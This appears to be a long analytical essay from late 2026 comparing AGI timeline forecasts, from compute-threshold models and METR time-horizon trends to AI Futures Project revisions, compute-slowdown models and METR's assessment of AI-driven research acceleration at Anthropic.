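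According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold growth. They were close on company spending and on how fast computation would get cheaper, but they didn't account for longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimated the yearly gain at 200%, or threefold. The error in algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

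Later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold depending on the task. Progress looks slower on easy tasks, such as the image classification behind Cotra's estimate, than on hard problems at the frontier of AI, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for easy tasks.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* compares growth of about 12-fold with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. That model had world output growing 3% a year, the share of output spent on computing growing 19%, and the share of computing used for training growing about 55%. Multiplying these gives

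1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 ≈ 1.9

so the computation in the largest run would grow about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured growth of four- to fivefold. By these figures, faster growth in raw computation explains nearly half of the error, and algorithms explain the rest.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's analysis, the new growth rates alone only move the date from 2040 to late 2034. To get 2030, Crox also has to use a much lower estimate of how much compute AGI requires.

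That estimate starts from the assumption that the best AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, with 1% to 10% as the reasonable range. The evidence includes METR's finding that such systems did about as well on RE-Bench as human researchers working for four hours, and interviews in which researchers told Epoch AI that software engineering would drive automation in the short term.

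Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1% automation to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. An AI already at 2.5% would have about 5.3 orders of magnitude left to go. The analysis puts the systems of late 2024 at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, so full automation would need

10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP

compared with 10^36 in the original model. With Davidson's old growth rates, this lower requirement moves the date from 2040 to 2032. With the new growth rates as well, the model gives late 2028.

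The 2030 figure is the mean date from a further set of scenarios, which the analysis calculates outside the model. In the central scenario, growth in computing slows modestly and AI can do all economic tasks by 2027 or 2028. The conservative scenario widens the gap between 1% and 100% automation to eight orders of magnitude and slows growth much more, which gives a date of about 2035. The aggressive scenario narrows the gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude, and AI automates everything by the end of 2026. That scenario has failed, since less than a month of 2026 remains.

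The report card's corrected growth rates come from measurements that Cotra and Davidson didn't have, but its lower requirement rests on a rough guess about the abilities of 2024 systems and on Davidson's original guess about the distance still to cover. According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In Davidson's model, however, correcting the growth rates of both computation and algorithms still gives a date in late 2034.

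### How the gap narrowed

The models in AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted superhuman coders between January 2027 and December 2028, about 15 years before Davidson's original dates for AGI in the early 2040s. AI 2027 predicted that such coders would lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, so the difference in milestones explains little of the gap.

Newer compute forecasts came closer to the horizon forecasts. Epoch AI's GATE, released a month before AI 2027, gives 2034, and the report card, also from 2025, gives 2030. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project narrowed the gap further by moving its date for a superhuman coder to December 2031, three to five years later than its old horizon model had given. By early 2026, Lifland's probable date for TED-AI, Kwa's date for 99% automation, and the dates from GATE and the report card all fell between 2030 and 2035.

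The horizon-based forecasts then moved again, this time earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project made its median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected. In November, its forecasters gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That is perhaps two to six years earlier than the 2030 to 2034 forecast by the updated compute models.

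But now the methods themselves may not disagree by that much. GATE is from 2025, and the report card starts from the AI systems of late 2024, so they may forecast later dates only because they use older evidence.

The November forecast also no longer relies much on task length. Its simpler methods extend trends in AI's research taste, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, and how much of their work it can do. Most of these methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations in which AI already speeds up progress as much as METR's latest report implies. Requiring the simulations to also match a lower estimate of the speed-up in May makes the date later, because AI's contribution must then have grown more slowly than in most of the simulations that match only the November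 estimate.

The August forecasts are fairer to compare because they still included a version based on task length. Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was then around the end of 2028. The report card's central scenario also has AI able to do all AI research by the end of 2028. Lifland expected the Automated Coder in January 2030. If the Superhuman AI Researcher took about another year, as Kokotajlo's dates imply, it would arrive around 2031, close to Kwa's date of 2032 for 99% automation.

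Other pairs of forecasts, such as Kokotajlo's and GATE's, match less well. But Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and still differed by 26 months on the Automated Coder, and their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart. A forecaster's choice of inputs can matter at least as much as whether the model bases its threshold on compute or task length.

### Whether the agreement is independent

Sarma and colleagues see the general move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. Besides compute models, they point to surveys of AI researchers and to Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. The median Metaculus forecast for a fairly undemanding version of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also warn that all the methods share serious limitations.

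Compute-threshold and horizon-based forecasts share data and methods as well as limitations. Epoch AI supplied the growth rates for the report card, wrote the code for Davidson's model and published GATE. The AI Futures Model uses Epoch AI's index of benchmark results to track capability and includes Davidson's equation for software progress.

But some errors in the shared data would affect the two methods differently. Suppose effective compute had been growing sixfold a year instead of 12-fold. In Davidson's model, crossing a gap of 5.3 orders of magnitude would take 6.8 years instead of 4.9, before allowing for any help from AI. The AI Futures Model fits task length to effective compute, so the slower growth would lower its estimate of the compute needed for each doubling of task length. With ten doublings of 4 months left, the wait would still be 40 months, as long as effective compute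 kept growing at its past rate. Agreement on a date therefore doesn't come only from using the same growth figures.

The report card's use of METR's results is a bigger problem. It reached 2030 by using tests of AI agents to lower the compute requirement, and the benchmark model in AI 2027 also relied on RE-Bench. Without that adjustment, the corrected model gives late 2034, which better reflects the compute method on its own. GATE's date of 2034 is almost the same, but it adds little evidence because GATE sets its compute requirement the same way as Cotra and Davidson and comes from the organisation that supplied the growth rates.

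The forecasters know one another's work well. Kokotajlo wrote most of the description of Davidson's framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and Davidson discussed the report card extensively with its author. When Kokotajlo estimated in August how fast AI's help to programmers was growing, he partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had also commented on the report card. People in such close contact probably share some errors.

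Hindsight is harder to allow for. By the time the report card appeared, many people in AI already expected AGI within a few years, and Astral Codex Ten remarks that the corrected date "matches the current vibes". People tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, so a date that matched expectations may have been checked less carefully. Nothing suggests that the report card's inputs were chosen to reach 2030, but the inputs it treats as plausible give dates from 2026 to 2035. The correction to the growth rates deserves more trust, because it replaced predictions with measurements and could have made the date later.

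In August, three versions of the AI Futures Project's model, based on task length, coding uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder when run with Kokotajlo's inputs. The agreement struck him because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and it made him slightly more confident.

The agreement supports his estimate of the threshold, but little else. All three versions use the same simulation of computing power, staff and automation, so a mistake in it would shift all three. The authors also acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs to fit their existing views without realising it. Lifland had seen the results of a simpler calculation before he chose some of his inputs.

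That simpler calculation is a better check because it needs neither compute nor task length. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028, six months after his overall median. The inputs are still one person's judgments, and he based them partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

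Revenue offers another rough check. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admits that the extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off. It is also unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. But the method does not rely on METR's tasks or on estimates of the brain, and it also gives a date in the early 2030s.

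The forecasts least open to hindsight are much older and could not have been adjusted to match METR's chart. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and from 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Both compared growing computing power with that of the brain. The AI Futures Project thinks the record of such forecasts is surprisingly good.

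The record is short, though, and people may remember these forecasts because their dates now look plausible. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same approach and expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999, he changed the date to 2040.

The date revisions of November 2026 are the weakest evidence of independent confirmation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their dates in response to the same METR report on progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz asks why they needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own pace. If several forecasters revise their dates because of one report, their agreement is only as reliable as that report.

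### Forecasters who expect later dates

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project is right to expect earlier dates than before, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody tries to slow down. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He points out that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

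The economist Ege Erdil disagrees more sharply. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. His date differs from the AI Futures Project's dates partly because full automation covers far more than AI research.

Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is close to the definition of TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of arriving a year sooner. Here they disagree about the pace of progress as well as the definition. Erdil is the first author of GATE, but the 2034 date it produces with its median parameters is not his own forecast.

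AI researchers as a group have given even later dates. Sarma and colleagues report medians of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These come from a survey in 2023, before METR had published any time horizons. A survey a year earlier had medians of 2060 and 2164. Estimates that move 13 and 48 years in one year are poor evidence for any particular date, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 had not seen today's coding agents.

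## How far the task-length trend depends on growth in computing power

Extending the line on METR's chart to future dates assumes that the causes of progress, such as computing power, staff and data, will keep growing as they have. The AI Futures Project thinks there is a significant chance that this growth will slow soon. Computing power and time horizons both grew at nearly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the chart can't show how much a slowdown would matter. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a model of how computing power affects time horizons.

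### The compute-slowdown model

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built one from two equations. *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is the compute used to train a model, *A* is the multiplier that converts it to effective compute, and *E* is the compute spent on experiments. The horizon depends only on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

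Algorithms improve according to Davidson's equation for software, but with experiment compute as the only research input:

*g*(*A*) = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *g* is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, the first equation gives

*g*(*Y*) = γ × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

In the second equation, *g*(*A*) settles at (λ/β) × *g*(*E*). If algorithms improved faster than that, *A*^(−β) would fall faster than *E*^λ rose, and progress would slow until the two balanced. While compute grows as fast as it does now, the adjustment takes months. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate *g*, then

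*g*(*Y*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has stayed constant, because otherwise steady growth in compute would not have produced steady growth in horizons.

They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. If compute grows at half that rate, doubling once a year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

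### A test on two model families

If the assumption about γ is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same algorithms and differ only in compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

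A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups across 30 data points, which covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same body of text, leaving the biggest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this test decisive, since it covers only two model families and some of the flattening remained. The test also doesn't address the second equation, because it holds algorithms fixed and so can't measure whether algorithmic progress comes from experiment compute. Both families date from 2024, before most developers began using reinforcement learning heavily, so γ may be different for current models.

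### A seven-year delay

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

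If compute growth slows, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation. The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons are shorter, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown. For example, if the horizon doubles every 7 months for two years and every 14 months after that, a milestone three doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away arrives 18 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives almost four years late.

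If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, a one-week horizon at 50% success was delayed by seven years instead of two. But in November METR already measured the best models at about a work week, about a year earlier than they would have reached it by doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes. The proportional rule might still hold, but a forecast that starts from the old trend gives dates that are too late.

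### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

The model does not include research labor, so it leaves out any speedup from AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without additional chips. They say the model holds only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

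In an appendix they add human labour, giving it about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out, so including labour changes the estimate only slightly.

With the appendix's values, total research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. No company can hire that fast, but AI assistance might make up the difference if the boost it gives each researcher grew about fourfold every year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by ten, and staff there informally report a factor of about twelve. The boost would have to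 keep growing, because a constant one raises the level of research effort but not its long-run growth.

Cotra based the estimate on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

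But training compute is only one of the two kinds of compute in the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would also limit what automated researchers could achieve, though less strictly than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

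### Kaplan's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed that it used more. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that the very strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

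This seems to contradict a model in which compute drives everything, but Kaplan also writes that compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent if the compute goes mainly into experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of research compute. A company could then keep its training runs modest, use most of its compute to find better algorithms, and still depend on chips for nearly all its progress.

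Kaplan's figures do change how much each kind of compute matters. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

*g*(*A*) = *g*(*Y*)/γ − *g*(*C*)

If task horizons doubled every seven months while training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms must have improved about 3.4-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from their data, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. If training compute only doubled each year, the same horizon growth would require algorithms to improve nearly sevenfold a year. The more of the horizon growth comes from algorithms, the less it would slow if training runs stopped getting larger, provided experiments continued to expand.

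Smaller training runs would also reduce the benefit from new ideas, because some algorithmic improvements help more in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is real but probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

The equation fits recent horizons less well. If training compute grew fourfold a year and γ were still 0.454, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require algorithms to improve about fortyfold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that they improve about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, but that figure measures how quickly developers learn to match existing capabilities with less compute. Fortyfold annual progress at the frontier would be remarkable,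 so probably either γ has risen or the equation leaves something out.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

The usual candidate is reinforcement learning. Developers had used very little of their training compute for it, so from 2024 they could expand it far faster than their total compute. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, and the company raises the share used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that growth drops to fourfold a year.

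*METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, used this reasoning to predict that progress would begin to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even a temporary speedup would have a large effect. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings, a gain equivalent to two extra years at the slower pace. Companies achieved this speedup without increasing their compute any faster than before, so horizon growth had already stopped being proportional to total compute.

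Kaplan's data support the claim that reinforcement learning, and the longer reasoning it makes possible, can produce large gains with hardly any improvement in the underlying text predictor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (the loss before reinforcement learning begins), but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137.

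Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including METR's time horizons. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models fitted the data best. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted.

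In Epoch AI's analysis, reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep, but the analysis can't show how long the steeper trend will last. Companies began using more computation to run their models at about the same time, so the causes are hard to separate.

So far the predicted slowdown has not appeared in METR's main series. Readers of the early-2026 article thought they saw it in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their older slope after o3. But METR reports no evidence that exponential growth is slowing, and the doubling time in its November update was about 3.6 months. The forecast for 2026 was therefore wrong, at least on software tasks that a program can check. Growth could still return to the old pace in 2027.

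Another cause may have taken over as the boost from reinforcement learning faded. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance mattered more at Anthropic in late 2025, and that AI assistance became the main cause later. Pretraining may also have contributed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, although capabilities did not speed up nearly as much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Claude Mythos's strong results early in the year. Such an increase would bring later progress forward and could not be repeated every year.

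In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's own data to argue that the 80% horizon on the company's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly speeds up progress where answers are easy to check. The projection has compute growing at its old pace until about 2028, so neither this result nor any other from 2026 is evidence of a compute slowdown.

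### What a slowdown would change

Plotting horizons against dates gives the same forecast as plotting them against effective compute, as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. If chips become scarce and AI labour can't make up for the shortage, effective compute will grow more slowly, and extending the trend by date will give a forecast that is too early.

If a forecast ignores a slowdown in computing growth, how much too early it is depends on the required horizon. Suppose the present horizon is 40 hours, it doubles every 3.6 months, and the pace halves after two years. A forecaster who considers one working month sufficient expects to reach it in about 7 months, before the slowdown begins. One who requires 125 years, as Lifland did in December 2025, would have to wait 67 months instead of 45. Much of the apparent disagreement about compute is therefore a disagreement about how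 much further the horizon must grow.

The compute threshold is disputed at any growth rate, but the dispute matters more if growth slows. Thresholds of 10^32 and 10^36 effective FLOP are four years apart if effective compute grows tenfold a year and 5.7 years apart if it grows fivefold. Whether AI can speed up its own development is also disputed regardless of a slowdown, because such a speedup would make horizons grow faster even if compute grew steadily.

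## How much recent agent progress changes each forecast

A horizon-based forecast uses METR's measurements directly, so a new agent can change both the estimated present horizon and the doubling time. Suppose 12 doublings remain and each takes 5.5 months, for a wait of 66 months. If the best agent's horizon turns out to be twice as long as expected, the wait falls by one doubling, or 5.5 months. If the forecaster instead concludes that horizons now double every 4 months, the wait falls by 18 months. A single strong result therefore affects the date mainly through what it suggests about the trend. Superexponential growth makes both effects smaller. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 4 months rather than 5.5 shortens the wait by about 11 months instead of 18.

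Cotra's biological anchors model has no term for what agents can do, so even impressive agent results change the forecast date only if the forecaster uses them to revise the compute requirement or the rate of algorithmic progress. In models like Davidson's, the forecaster can also use them to revise the share of tasks AI can already do.

An impressive agent can move estimates of the computation required in either direction. It suggests that less computation might be enough, but it also shows that the computation used to train it was not enough, since people still do AI research. Cotra reasoned this way in 2020 when she ruled out training runs that companies had already tried. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of her lifetime hypothesis, so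 anyone updating her distribution should now remove more than half of that hypothesis's probability, which makes the forecast slightly later.

The estimate of algorithmic progress is easier to update. If a developer trains a much better agent without using more compute, the developer's methods must have improved. Suppose automating AI research requires a million times today's effective compute, and training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Raising the estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to sixfold shortens the wait from 5.8 years to 4.5. The forecaster still needs a way to convert an agent's results into an equivalent amount of compute.

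The share of tasks automated can matter just as much. Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that starting from 20% would take four. If a forecaster watches agents work and raises their estimate of what AI can do from 1% of tasks to 20%, the remaining gap shrinks by two orders of magnitude, or two years at tenfold annual growth. METR's tasks are a poor guide to that share because they come mostly from software.

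### Whether METR's results rule out the shortest anchor

Astral Codex Ten concludes that METR's results rule out the "seconds" biological anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds but isn't AGI.

This doesn't follow from Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, which is about how soon feedback arrives during training. The finished model would still have to complete long tasks, as it would under all her other hypotheses. The conclusion would follow if the hypothesis were about the length of task an AI must handle, which is roughly how Astral Codex Ten describes it.

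METR's measurements support a conclusion about that hypothesis only with the added premise that a model trained on feedback within seconds can only complete tasks that take seconds. Language models are evidence against this premise. Most of their early training scores each predicted word almost at once, yet agents built on them complete tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning complicates the example because its rewards may come only at the end of a long task. The average feedback delay for current agents could therefore be much longer than a second, but a METR horizon doesn't show how long.

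To count against the short-horizon hypothesis, a training run would have to be as large as the hypothesis requires, provide feedback within minutes, and still fail to produce a transformative model. The hypothesis's median estimate is 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 140 times the 7 × 10^28 FLOP in the example above. If agents can already do days of work after much smaller runs, that is weak evidence that short feedback is enough.

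Rejecting the short anchor because of good news about agents would also, oddly, delay the forecast. Cotra gave that anchor 20% of her probability. If that probability went to the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, the median requirement would rise from about the middle of the medium-horizon distribution to about five sixths of the way up, ignoring overlaps between distributions.

Astral Codex Ten avoids this by dropping the years-long anchor as well. Few human projects take years, and people can usually split those that do into shorter pieces. With only the hours-to-days anchor left, the date hardly changes. But splitting a project shortens the tasks an agent has to complete, which again is little evidence of how quickly feedback must arrive during training.

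### Cotra's January forecast and the April revisions

Cotra's predictions for 2026 used task horizons. On 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

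METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By 5 March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The January forecast of growth from 5 to 24 hours in a year implied doubling about every five months, while growth from 12 to 100 hours in the remaining ten months would require doubling every 3.3 months.

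The 12-hour estimate alone could not justify such a large change, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and included the little over six hours that the old trend would have predicted. Cotra put more weight on how many of METR's longest tasks the model could solve, and on projects outside the suite, such as agents writing a web browser and moving a large game to a new platform. Those projects would take a person many weeks or months.

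In November, the best models METR measured on its new suite had a time horizon of about a work week. That is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well short of the March guess, although the new suite contains different tasks. A 100-hour horizon is about 1.3 doublings longer, which would take nearly five months at the November pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

Cotra also questioned whether very long horizons are necessary. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years consist largely of shorter pieces. If long projects could always be divided this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage one another and make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month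 project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But an agent result that supports this view would lower the estimate of the horizon needed to automate AI research, as well as raise the estimate of agents' current horizon.

In April, the AI Futures Project revised the inputs to its model. It switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

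In the steady-growth example with 12 doublings left, Kokotajlo's new doubling time brings the forecast forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another 6. His actual forecast moved by about a year and a half. The real model includes superexponential growth and automation, so the effects of these two changes don't simply add, but the doubling time probably mattered most.

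Much of that change may have come from a change in how METR measures horizons rather than from new progress. For models released since 2023, METR's new task suite lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.4 months to 4.3, and the forecasters' estimates before and after were close to those figures. The group also noted that the newest models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024.

The group also considered evidence that did not enter the horizon calculation directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Researchers whom the group respects at AI companies also kept predicting earlier dates for automated research than the group did. The group gave their views only a little weight because many other researchers expect later dates.

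### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment measured the pace of AI progress at one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

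METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

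The same calculation for models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Forecasts also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included. A forecaster who relies on public releases, such as those in METR's horizon chart, would see the acceleration late.

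EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which some employees reported a twelvefold speed-up. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

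A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra worked through the steps. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. They would need to improve at

2 + *g*(training compute) / *g*(algorithms)

times their old rate, where each *g* is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale before the acceleration. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast.

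If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same experiment compute takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Another forecaster could get a much lower figure by assuming that Anthropic also expanded its experiments.

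According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

The redactions matter partly because Anthropic's public statements had been less informative than its private ones. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic considered a true figure above two plausible. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated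 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. If they had, the November result was a less sudden jump than it looked from outside.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its model

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If AECI rises 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

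1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The uncertainty in METR's estimate also makes the AI-driven speed-up uncertain. An overall pace of 1.3 times the old one would imply an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.24 times, while a pace of three times the old one would imply 2.6 times.

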